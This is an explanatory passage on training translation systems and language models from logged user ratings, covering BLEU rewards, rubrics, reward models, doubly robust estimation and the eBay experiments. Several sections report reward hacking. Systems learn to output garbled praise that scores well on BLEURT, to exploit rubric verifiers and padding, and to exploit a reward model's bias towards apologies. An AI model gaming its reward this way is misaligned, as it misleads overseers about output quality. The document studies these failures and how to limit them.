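The second formula rescales the sampled outputs' probabilities so that they add up to one. The exponent α controls how strongly the most probable outputs dominate. Whole sentences often differ in probability by factors of thousands, so with α at 1 a single output could take nearly all the weight. Kreutzer and colleagues give α as 0.05 in their main text and 0.005 in their appendix. At 0.05, an output a thousand times more probable than another gets only 1.4 times the other's weight.

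For input A, with α at 1 and all three candidates in the sample, the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70. Training pushes each output up or down in proportion to its weight times the gap between its score and this average. The gaps are +0.30 for a1, −0.10 for a2 and −0.60 for a3. The average serves as a baseline specific to input A, whereas methods that use single ratings have to estimate such a baseline.

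However, a2 loses probability even though users would give it five stars. No output can score higher than the reference, so a2 cannot beat a1 however good it is. Partial credit is more useful when the new system doesn't yet favour a1. If the system gave a1, a2 and a3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the expected reward would be 0.34, and training would raise the probabilities of both a1 and a2. The probability of a2 would start to fall only when the expected reward passed 0.6.

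Minimum risk training also lets the system practise on its own outputs. Imitation teaches it to choose each word after a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 outputs per input and always added the reference, so at least one candidate had a high score. Kreutzer and colleagues sampled only five. To keep training stable, they combined the two methods:

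mixed objective = λ × imitation + minimum risk training

The imitation term is the log-probability of the pseudo-reference, and λ sets its weight. This term still pulls the system towards the reference when all five samples are poor.

A system learns little from a pseudo-reference that it wrote itself, because a1 is already its top output. On eBay, the production system wrote the logged outputs, and a different system was trained on them. That system had never been trained on product titles before, and most of its gain seems to have come from exposure to titles rather than from the star ratings.

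### Scoring against the user's query

eBay's search log offered something else to score against. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, the site translated it into English and searched for products, and the shopper then saw the product titles in Spanish translation. When the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. Kreutzer and colleagues assumed that people who search for a product want titles that use their own words for it. The click determined which titles entered the log, and the query supplied the score.

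The paper removed examples in which the query and its translation were identical, or in which more than 90% of the translated query's words were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 examples, or 15% of the collection. A word-match function gives each word of a translated title a 1 if the query contains it and a 0 if it doesn't. The paper defines query recall as the sum of these values divided by the number of words in the title.

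The paper's example doesn't follow its printed formula. A shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", meaning "bicycle lock", and clicked on a title of 16 Spanish words. The title contains "bicicleta" twice but uses "bloqueo" and "cerradura" for "lock" instead of "candado". The paper gives a recall of 0.5, which is the share of query words found in the title. The printed formula would give 2/16, or 0.125. Adding an unrelated word to the title would lower the score under the printed formula but wouldn't change the share of query words found.

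The match function can also reward words separately. Sentence BLEU gives every word of a translation the same credit, but a word-level match can reward "candado" and not the word beside it. The word-level objective as printed multiplies the rewards of all the words in a title, so one word outside the query would make the product zero. Nearly every real title has such a word, so the trained system probably combined the rewards in some other way.

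They also loosened the match to allow for typing errors and for the word fragments the system builds its output from. An output term matches if it is a fragment of a query word or differs from one by only a few letters. This limit is so loose for short words that any two two-letter words match.

This method needs imitation because, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out, the system would otherwise learn to produce only the query words. For example, "candado bicicleta" has a perfect score under either version of recall, although it omits the product's alarm. Imitating the logged title keeps the rest of the content, and the match reward corrects individual words. The system is still more likely to drop words that aren't in the query. For a product described as shoe boxes for men and women, the trained system picked up "para" ("for") from the query but left out the mention of women.

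### BLEUBERI and reference answers for chatbots

Word matching suits translation because the source text fixes most of the content. Two good replies to a chatbot request may share few words, and researchers long considered BLEU, a word-matching metric, useless for judging them. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU works better for this than its reputation suggests.

The researchers began with 889 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Five large language models wrote reference answers to the same prompts, and the researchers used BLEU to score each reply against these references. The reply with the higher score was the one the user had preferred in 74.2% of pairs. Two trained reward models matched users' preferences in 76.7% and 77.6% of pairs, though the paper's introduction gives the second figure as 75.6%.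 Always choosing the longer reply matched 65.1%, so part of the agreement could come from length.

Reference quality mattered a great deal. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, while one from a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, reached only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the replies. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

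Chang and colleagues then trained models with BLEU as the reward. They ran each starting model on 50,000 prompts and kept the 5,000 on which its replies had the lowest BLEU. The model wrote eight replies to each of these prompts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average score of the eight from each reply's score and divides the result by their standard deviation. Training then makes replies above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

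The prompts and their references came from Tulu 3, a public training collection. People wrote 45.2% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. This makes the collection a better source of references than a log of one system's well-rated outputs, since many of its references came from people or models more capable than the model being trained.

The table gives average scores on four chatbot benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. "Longer imitation" used as many training steps as GRPO.

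| Starting model | Before training | Imitation, one pass | Longer imitation | GRPO with reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

The BLEU reward performed nearly as well as the reward model, and slightly better on Llama. But on every model, at least one version of imitation did better than the BLEU reward using the same references. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair, but the benchmark scores give little reason to prefer scoring new outputs to imitating the references.

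The BLEU-trained 7B model had some advantages that the averages don't show. It made better-supported factual claims than the reward-model and imitation versions on two of three question sets, and it did about as well as the reward-model version on creative tasks (66.7 against 67.2).

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of outputs from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained 7B models. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained model's output in the remaining 47.5%. Both annotators were co-authors, but they had not seen the outputs before and didn't know which model had written which.

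The 7B model's average score depended heavily on which 1,000 prompts it was trained on: 45.3 with the hardest, 40.7 with a random selection and 33.4 with the easiest, which was below its starting score. Replacing the original references for the hardest 1,000 with Claude's lowered the average to 42.4, and using Gemini's long references lowered it to 34.6, barely above the starting score.

### Measures that accept different wording

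Later tests of BLEU as a reward were less encouraging. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. The model averaged 31.6 on five benchmarks when trained with a BLEU reward, 36.3 with imitation and 37.3 with a reward model. The random selection may explain part of the gap, because BLEUBERI depended heavily on hard prompts.

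Jiang and colleagues replaced BLEU with a narrower check. A language model extracts the key points of a reference answer and a few keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. The content score depends on how many of these keywords an output contains in the right order, and short programs check the output's length and formatting. The change raised the average to 39.8. The rest of the wording can vary, but an output could contain every keyword and still get the facts wrong.

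Another solution is to train the measure itself. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a small model, PrefBERT, on 19,000 answers, each with a reference and a quality rating from 1 to 5. PrefBERT reads the reference and a new answer and predicts the new answer's rating. A GPT-4 judge initially gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model an average score of 3.59 out of 5. The average rose to 3.98 after training with PrefBERT as the reward, but fell to 3.37 with ROUGE-L, another word-overlap measure, and to 3.49 with BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words' meanings.

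Imitation did far worse here, scoring 2.59. The likely reason is the references, which included answers by Reddit users and by an OpenAI model from 2022. The Qwen model already had extensive training as an assistant, so copying these texts probably made it worse. Chang and colleagues had started from models without that training. An operator with an old log has the same problem if the new system already writes better than the one that produced the pseudo-references.

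A language model can also judge an output after reading the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on human-labelled pairs. References from GPT-4o raised the models' average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%. The models needed detailed instructions on how to use the reference; an earlier prompt that merely included it reached only 74.0%. When models judged their own outputs this way and trained on the results, they did about as well as with a trained reward model and clearly better than after imitation alone.

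A more flexible measure is not necessarily a safer reward. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to optimise translation systems for several measures, including BLEURT, a neural measure that can credit paraphrases. When they trained an English-German system to maximise BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The system had begun to translate unrelated sentences as garbled praise for a hotel's location and staff, which scored 0.87 on BLEURT even when the reference was just "123".

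BLEU did not collapse in this way, but training for it gave no further gain on English-German. Optimising one measure also tends to improve mainly that measure, as *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports for spoken question answering.

Stricter checks avoid some of this but work for fewer tasks. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one and accept any method of reaching it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that after training with such a check, the quality of open-ended answers was low whichever prompts the researchers used. When they trained with a reward model instead, the score for chat quality was 34.3 with mathematics prompts and 61.2 with chat prompts.

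### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the reference text with a list of criteria for one prompt. People can write it, or a language model can derive it from a good answer. Another model, the verifier, then decides which criteria an output meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. The reward is the total weight of the good criteria met and the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, with minus signs ignored in both totals.

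Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for mentioning a side effect and −2 for advising the patient to stop treatment. An answer that gives the right dose but omits the side effect gets 5 points, plus 2 for not advising the patient to stop, so it scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Wording doesn't affect the score, so two very different answers can both get full marks.

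The verifier can make mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them during training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, and had three stronger models check the criteria that the verifier newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on the medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In a typical error, the verifier accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

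Better verification solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, so adding material usually raised the score.

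Two later methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit by changing them during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that a trick such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary doesn't always earn points. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria once they no longer distinguish between the model's outputs. Neither change by itself ensures that the rubric penalises what users dislike.

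Low-rated outputs could help show what an answer should avoid, but bandit-to-supervised conversion discards them. Some methods compare a preferred answer with a rejected one to derive criteria, which can cover both what to include and what to avoid. These methods need both answers for the same prompt, which a log of single ratings lacks.

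## How does a reward model learn from ratings, and what does it add?

A reward model predicts the rating a user would give an output. It learns from both low and high ratings, and needs neither a reference nor a second output for comparison. After training, it can score any number of new outputs, using very little computation for each.

### Regression on ratings

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model for translations by regression, which means fitting its predictions to numerical ratings. Training minimises the mean squared error:

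loss = mean over the log of (δ − r̂(x,y))²

Here δ is the user's rating and r̂(x,y) is the estimated reward.

Suppose three users rate the same translation 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Predicting 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.104. Predicting their average, 0.75, gives 0.042, the lowest error possible. The mean squared error of a prediction p equals the variance of the ratings plus (average rating − p)², and the choice of p affects only the second part. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the estimated reward for an output is therefore the average rating that users give it for that input.

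Most outputs in a log have only one rating, so the model has to pool ratings of outputs that resemble each other. This averages out much of the noise, but the model also learns any bias that users share. If attractive photos add 0.25 to every rating, all predictions will be 0.25 too high, which is harmless when comparing translations. But if shoes tend to have better photos than spare parts, the model learns to associate words from shoe titles with high ratings, and may then give higher scores to translations that use them.

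Users can also introduce bias by choosing what they rate. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a language model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. A reward model trained on such a log makes stable predictions that inherit this bias. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models can remove the bias, if the operator can also rerun each model on stored inputs. The large log then only makes the estimates more precise. They compared six ways of using the log and the experiment on summarisation and coding tasks, and none was consistently best.

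### Skewed ratings, strict raters and yes-or-no signals

Ratings are often skewed towards the top of the scale, as they were on eBay. In a log where 90% of ratings are five stars (a reward of 1) and 10% are one star (a reward of 0), the average reward is 0.9. If a certain mistake raises the chance of one star to 30%, the best prediction for outputs with that mistake is 0.7, which looks like the score of a good translation.

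Predictions therefore cluster around the mean, and they cluster more tightly when the model explains less of the variance in the ratings. If it explains a quarter of the variance, its predictions have half the standard deviation of the ratings. This shrinkage doesn't change which output ranks higher. With a KL penalty, halving all differences in reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so an operator can partly compensate for the shrinkage by choosing a smaller τ.

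An operator can also give rare ratings more weight. If each one-star rating in the skewed log counts nine times, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the best prediction for outputs with the mistake falls from 0.7 to 0.21. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.29. But the model no longer predicts the average rating, so it can't be used directly to estimate how users would rate a new system. Accidental one-star ratings also count nine times.

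*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, instead uses weights to correct for users rating more often when they feel strongly about a reply. It estimates the probability that a reply gets feedback and gives more weight to feedback that was unlikely. It also uses a loss that corrects for mistaken clicks. The paper reports gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks for language models trained with the resulting rewards. But the weights can only correct for what the method can predict, and the reply alone doesn't reveal when two users react differently to it and only the angry one rates it.

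Strict and lenient raters cause another distortion. Three stars from someone who averages two is higher praise than three stars from someone who averages four. To correct for this, Kreutzer and colleagues normalized the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. They then averaged over raters and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. Normalizing raised agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correction is hard to use on many product logs, because a user who rated only once has no spread to divide by. It also hides real differences in quality if one rater happened to get worse translations.

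For yes-or-no signals, such as thumbs or the hearts in Meta's chatbot data, the usual loss is cross-entropy. It is −log p if the user pressed the button and −log(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability of a press. If 70% of users press the button, the best prediction is 0.7, the same as with squared error. The losses differ for rare events. When a user does press the button, lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the squared error only from 0.98 to 0.998, but it raises the cross-entropy from 4.6 to 6.9. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily.

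### Filling in the missing rewards

Suppose a reward model makes these predictions for the example log:

| Output | Current probability | User's reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| a2 | 0.3 | missing | 0.80 |
| a3 | 0.2 | missing | 0.20 |
| b1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| b2 | 0.3 | missing | 0.60 |
| b3 | 0.1 | missing | 0.10 |

The current policy's expected reward for input A is now 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.63. For B it is 0.40, so the mean is 0.515. From the ratings alone, the operator could tell only that this mean lay between 0.26 and 0.71.

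The model also ranks a2 above a1, a ranking no user gave. This inference might be sound, if a2 uses phrases that users rated highly in other sentences, or it might be an error. With a1 as a pseudo-reference, a2 could never have ranked first. A reward model can identify outputs better than any in the log, but its scores for them can also be wrong.

### How well reward models work with few ratings

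Kreutzer and colleagues improved a neural translation system using ratings of only 800 translations. Sixteen university students rated the translations, which were of TED talks from German into English. Training on the logged ratings with self-normalised DPM raised the system from 27.0 to 27.5 BLEU. When the system instead sampled new translations and a reward model scored them, it reached 28.1.

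Simulated ratings, based on sentence BLEU against human references, gave 28.2 BLEU with the same method, so noise in the students' ratings made very little difference. Scoring every sampled translation directly against its reference gave 32.5. The reward model therefore missed most of the possible gain, because it generalised poorly from 800 translations. Its predictions correlated with TER at only −0.22, where −1 would be perfect. The students' ratings may not account for all of the 1.1 BLEU gain either, because 80% of the reward model's training batches used other translations, scored with sentence BLEU.

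*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared a learned reward with ROUGE, the usual word-overlap measure for summaries. The study used 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, each with ratings from five crowd workers. The reward model read the article and the summary but no reference summary. When the model was trained by regression, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the human ratings of held-out summaries. The best version of ROUGE reached only 0.29, even though it had a reference. A reward model trained on pairs made from the same ratings did slightly better, at 0.51, and was used to train summarisers.

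Their cleanest test changed only the reward used to train the part of a summariser that selects sentences. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward and 2.20 with the learned reward. The learned reward gave the better summary for 75% of the articles, and ROUGE did for 15%. But the version trained on ROUGE scored one point higher on ROUGE. Six of its 20 summaries contained repetition, compared with two from the other version.

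The test covered only twenty articles, but the result is clear enough to show that a few thousand ratings can produce a better reward than word overlap. The ratings were also much better than those in a product log. Five people rated each summary, and each article had five summaries from different sources, so the model could learn what separates a good summary from a bad one of the same text.

### The doubly robust estimate

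The reward model predicts 0.70 for a1, although the log contains a real rating of 0.75. A doubly robust estimate uses both. It starts with the model's predictions for all outputs and then adds a correction for its error on the output that was rated:

estimate for x = Σ π(y|x) × r̂(x,y) + π(y₀|x) / μ(y₀|x) × (δ − r̂(x,y₀))

Here y₀ is the logged output, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The operator averages the result over the log.

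In the example log, every propensity is 1. For input A, the model's prediction for a1 was 0.05 too low, so the estimate is 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.655. For input B, its prediction for b1 was 0.10 too high, so the estimate is 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.34. These corrections lower the mean estimate from 0.515 to 0.4975.

#### Why it is more precise

The advantage over inverse propensity scoring is easiest to see with random logging. In the earlier case, the system sampled its outputs and the new policy gave a1, a2 and a3 probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The new policy's true average reward for A was 0.80, but the reward model alone estimates 0.66. The table shows what a single visit contributes to each of the other estimates.

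| Output shown | Chance | Reward | Weight | Inverse propensity scoring | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.68 |
| a2 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.66 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.06 |
| a3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.71 |

Both methods average exactly 0.80, but the values in the last column have a standard deviation of 0.17 instead of 0.79, so the operator needs about a twentieth as many visits for the same precision. The values vary less because the large weights now multiply the model's errors instead of the full rewards. More generally, *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) splits the variance into noise in the rewards, which no model can remove, and the model's squared error, which is zero for a perfect model.

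An operator can reduce the variance further by multiplying every prediction by a factor c. With random logging, this leaves the average unchanged, because the formula adds and subtracts the same amount. Writing X for the reward and Y for the prediction, the part that varies is X − cY, and its variance is

Var(X) + c² × Var(Y) − 2c × Cov(X,Y)

This is smallest when c = Cov(X,Y) / Var(Y), the slope of the line that best predicts rewards from the model's predictions. If the predictions are too close to their mean, the slope is above 1 and multiplying by c spreads them out.

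#### Which guarantee deterministic logging breaks

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is correct. If the propensities are correct, the weighted corrections cancel the model's errors on average, however inaccurate the model is. If the model is correct, the corrections average to zero whatever the weights are.

Deterministic logging breaks the first guarantee, because outputs that could never enter the log get no correction. On the example log, the correction for A replaces the prediction for a1 with its rating and leaves the predictions for a2 and a3 unchanged. The resulting estimate, 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20, is also 0.655. It is correct only if the reward model correctly predicts the ratings of the unrated outputs.

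Suppose again that users would give a2 five stars, a3 two stars, and b2 and b3 one star each. The current policy's true average is then 0.4375. The doubly robust estimate of 0.4975 is closer than the reward model's 0.515, and much closer than DPM's 0.2625. Most of the remaining error comes from b2, for which the model predicts 0.60 instead of 0.

The scaling factor is also no longer neutral. When c is 1.35, a1 still counts as 0.75, but a2 counts as 1.35 × 0.80 = 1.08, more than a five-star rating counts. The estimate for the same policy rises from 0.4975 to 0.58 without any new evidence.

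In some products, users' choice of which items to click is another source of randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses it for ranked lists that the system always shows in the same order. The method weights by the probability of a click instead of the probability of a display, and adding a reward model to it lowers the variance without adding bias. This source of randomness is missing when a user sees only one translation, because there are no items to choose between.

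### Learning from simulated ratings

When the doubly robust estimate is used as the training objective, probability taken from one output moves towards outputs with higher estimated rewards. For input B, b1 counts as 0.25, b2 as 0.60 and b3 as 0.10, with an average of 0.34. Training therefore makes b1 and b3, which are below the average, less probable and b2 more probable. Lawrence and colleagues point out that this avoids the odd maximum of self-normalised DPM. The new objective also increases when the system makes other promising outputs more probable, including ones that aren't in the log.

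Lawrence and colleagues tested what they call the doubly controlled objective, which combines self-normalisation with a reward model. It divides the sum of the weighted corrections by the total probability of the logged outputs, which changes the 0.4975 in the example to 0.483. No system can add up the predictions for every possible translation, so they added up only those for the 1,000 most probable ones.

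The reward model was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of ten decision trees. It predicted sentence BLEU from the translation system's own features. On the TED talks, its prediction for a typical sentence was off by 15 BLEU points, but its average prediction was off by only 0.67. On news, these errors were 10.9 and 0.23 points.

The table compares the gains in test-set BLEU with those of self-normalised DPM. With sampled outputs, the objectives used the proper propensities.

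| Training method | TED, deterministic log | TED, sampled outputs | News, deterministic log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised DPM | +0.67 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| Doubly controlled | +1.41 | +2.04 | +1.05 |
| Doubly controlled, optimal scaling | +2.02 | +2.09 | +1.13 |
| Tuning on human references | +2.82 | +2.82 | +2.81 |

On TED talks, the reward model tripled the gain from the deterministic log, bringing it to within 0.8 BLEU of the gain from tuning on references. On news, the reward model added only 0.19 BLEU. The scaling factor explains part of this gap. It averaged 1.35 on TED talks, so rewards varied about a third more than the predictions did. On news it never exceeded 1.14, and scaling made no significant difference. The TED log was also four times as large as the news log.

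The doubly controlled objective without scaling gained 0.63 more on TED talks with random logging than with deterministic logging. None of the other differences between the two kinds of logging was significant, and Lawrence and colleagues conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable in practice. Simulated ratings are limited evidence for that conclusion. Their translation system also had only 12 adjustable weights for TED talks and 14 for news, compared with millions or billions in a neural network, so it had little room to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

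The ranking of the methods fits later work on evaluation. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) states its main result in its title. "Additive control variate" is the statistical term for a correction like the reward model's, which the formula adds and subtracts.

### Doubly robust training for language models

In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much bias a reward model introduces when it replaces users' ratings. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency tested an extreme case with the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024). Each text in their data had one numerical rating. In one dataset, people read texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong and then said how strongly the US should support Hong Kong.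 The researchers trained a reward model on the same data with every rating negated, so the most persuasive texts appeared to be the worst.

Training on this reward model alone made the language model significantly worse than training on the correct one. The doubly robust version also used the reversed reward model but corrected it with the genuine ratings. Its results improved slightly instead of getting worse, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why.

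When the ratings were correct, the benefit of a reward model depended on how accurate its predictions were. The table shows the estimated average reward after training, where higher is better. For the hate speech data, a higher reward means less hateful text.

| Training | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the texts only | 0.219 | 24.5 |
| Reward model only | 0.244 | 22.3 |
| Propensity weighting only | 0.230 | 26.0 |
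| Doubly robust | 0.245 | 25.2 |

Whether a comment is hateful is fairly easy to predict, and the doubly robust method did best on that task, by a small margin. The effect of a political text on its readers is much harder to predict. On that task, using the reward model alone gave worse results than using no ratings at all, and adding it to propensity weighting also made the results worse. Comparisons by GPT-4 were consistent with these results, but human judges agreed only weakly with GPT-4 and with one another.

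Lin and colleagues argue that their propensities are known because annotators got texts at random. That argument covers only the texts in the dataset. Any new text the language model writes had no chance of being shown, so the strict guarantee fails here too. In practice, they estimated the propensities with a language model trained on the same texts. This gives similar new texts a positive estimated probability, but it doesn't supply ratings for them.

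Most later work uses pairs of replies. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) combine a model of human preferences with an estimate of the logging policy, which produced the logged replies. They prove that the bias depends on the product of the errors in these two parts, so halving both errors cuts the bias to a quarter. In a test on film reviews, they replaced the preference model with random numbers, and the method's result was still close to the true value as long as the estimate of the logging policy was right. When both parts were wrong, the error was much larger and hardly shrank beyond 800 examples.

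GPT-4o chose the method's summaries of Reddit posts over those from seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On a dialogue dataset, the version that used the same reward model as PPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO. The proofs assume that no reply is vastly more probable under the new policy than under the old one. This assumption fails if the old system was deterministic and training favours an output that it never showed.

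### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model can predict the logged ratings accurately and still work poorly for training. Suppose 100 translations of a sentence are equally good, and the model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the 100 predictions will typically be about 0.25 too high. With 10,000 translations, it will be nearly 0.4 too high. Training raises the probability of the outputs with the highest predictions, so it favours overestimates even when the reward model has no overall bias.

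The errors also grow as the outputs become less like the rated ones. A production log contains almost no gibberish, so the reward model has no low ratings from which to learn that gibberish is bad. It may give gibberish a score near the average, or a high score based on a few words that usually go with good ratings. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, and the language model trained on its scores exploited this.

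In the example log, the reward model overestimates b2 in this way. Training on the reward model without restraint would give b2 a probability of 1. The predicted reward for B would rise from 0.40 to 0.60, but the true reward would fall from 0.15 to 0.

### Staying close to the rated outputs

One restraint is to favor more probable outputs when sampling during training. Kreutzer and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.5 to keep the system from producing translations far from those the reward model had learned from. This setting squares the probabilities of the possible next words and rescales them to add up to one, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. They obtained all of their gains from estimated rewards with this setting, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

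The more common restraint is the KL penalty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a typical part of training on learned rewards for this reason. With τ at 0.5, the best policy for input B under the example's predictions gives b1 a probability of 0.52, b2 0.43 and b3 0.05. The predicted reward rises to 0.44, while the true reward still falls, to 0.13, though by much less than without the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage without correcting the reward. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs succeeded without the penalty, but the runs it cites were on reasoning tasks, and at least one used fixed rules as the reward instead of a learned model.

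When the reward model is right, the penalty holds back useful changes. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which deals with image generators, warns that it can slow real improvement along with the improvement in measured reward. One way to reduce this problem is to reset the reference during training, so that the penalty applies to distance from a recent version of the system. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such resets worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the system near outputs on which the reward model had already proved accurate.

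A different penalty gives a firmer guarantee. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), Huang and colleagues showed that chi-squared regularisation offers protection that the KL penalty cannot. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm, and then subtracts 1. If training raises an output from 0.001 to 0.1, that output adds 0.1 × log(100) = 0.46 to the KL divergence but 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the chi-squared divergence. The stronger penalty falls on outputs that used to be rare, which are the ones least likely to have ratings. It also yields a limit:

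average overestimate under the new policy ≤ √(1 + chi-squared divergence) × typical error under the old policy

The typical error is the root mean squared error over all the outputs the old policy could produce. A deterministic log contains only that policy's most probable outputs, so an operator can't measure the error from the log and doesn't know the limit.

Operators can also train several reward models and distrust outputs on which the models disagree. *Goodhart in the Planner* lists such ensembles among the methods that reduce over-optimisation, and *GRPO-Guard* adds that they take considerably more computation. Ensembles help less when all the models learned from the same log, because a bias in the ratings will appear in every model.

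None of these restraints adds a rating for b2. If the operator releases the new system and one user gives b2 one star, that rating replaces the prediction of 0.60, and the estimate for the old policy on input B falls from 0.34 to 0.16, close to the true 0.15. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tries to get some of this benefit without asking users. It updates the reward model using the language model's internal activity, which differs between normal replies and those that exploit the reward. New ratings also go out of date, because the next round of training produces new outputs, and the largest overestimates will again tend to be among those that nobody has rated.

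## What happened when all three were tried on eBay's logs?

Before 2018, machine translation researchers had tested learning from single ratings only with simulated ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues were the first to try it with real users of a commercial site, testing all three kinds of reward on eBay's product titles. Neither users' star ratings nor a reward model trained on them improved the translations. Reference scoring improved them a lot, but most of that gain came from imitating the logged translations.

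### The logs and the starting system

When visitors to eBay's Spanish site moved the mouse over a translated title, they saw the English original and five stars with a request to rate the translation. The log held 69,412 titles with about 148,000 ratings, roughly two per title, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars. The ratings were available only as averages, so the researchers couldn't correct for strict and lenient raters, according to Kreutzer's more detailed account in her dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (2020). A second log held 164,065 titles that shoppers had clicked after a search, each with the shopper's query.

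The system to be improved had been trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, including some from parliamentary debates and film subtitles but none from product titles. The translations in the star log came from eBay's production system. The table shows how the trained systems performed on 1,000 other titles with human reference translations. The "mixed objective" combines imitation with minimum risk training.

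| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| DPM on the stars | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| DPM on shuffled stars | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Doubly controlled, with reward model | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Imitation, all rated titles | 31.98 | 51.08 |
| Mixed objective, all rated titles | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Mixed objective, five-star titles only | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Mixed objective, random subset of equal size | 34.16 | 48.12 |
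| Mixed objective, all clicked titles | 34.39 | 47.94 |
| Query matching plus imitation, clicked titles | 34.52 | 46.91 |

### What the stars measured

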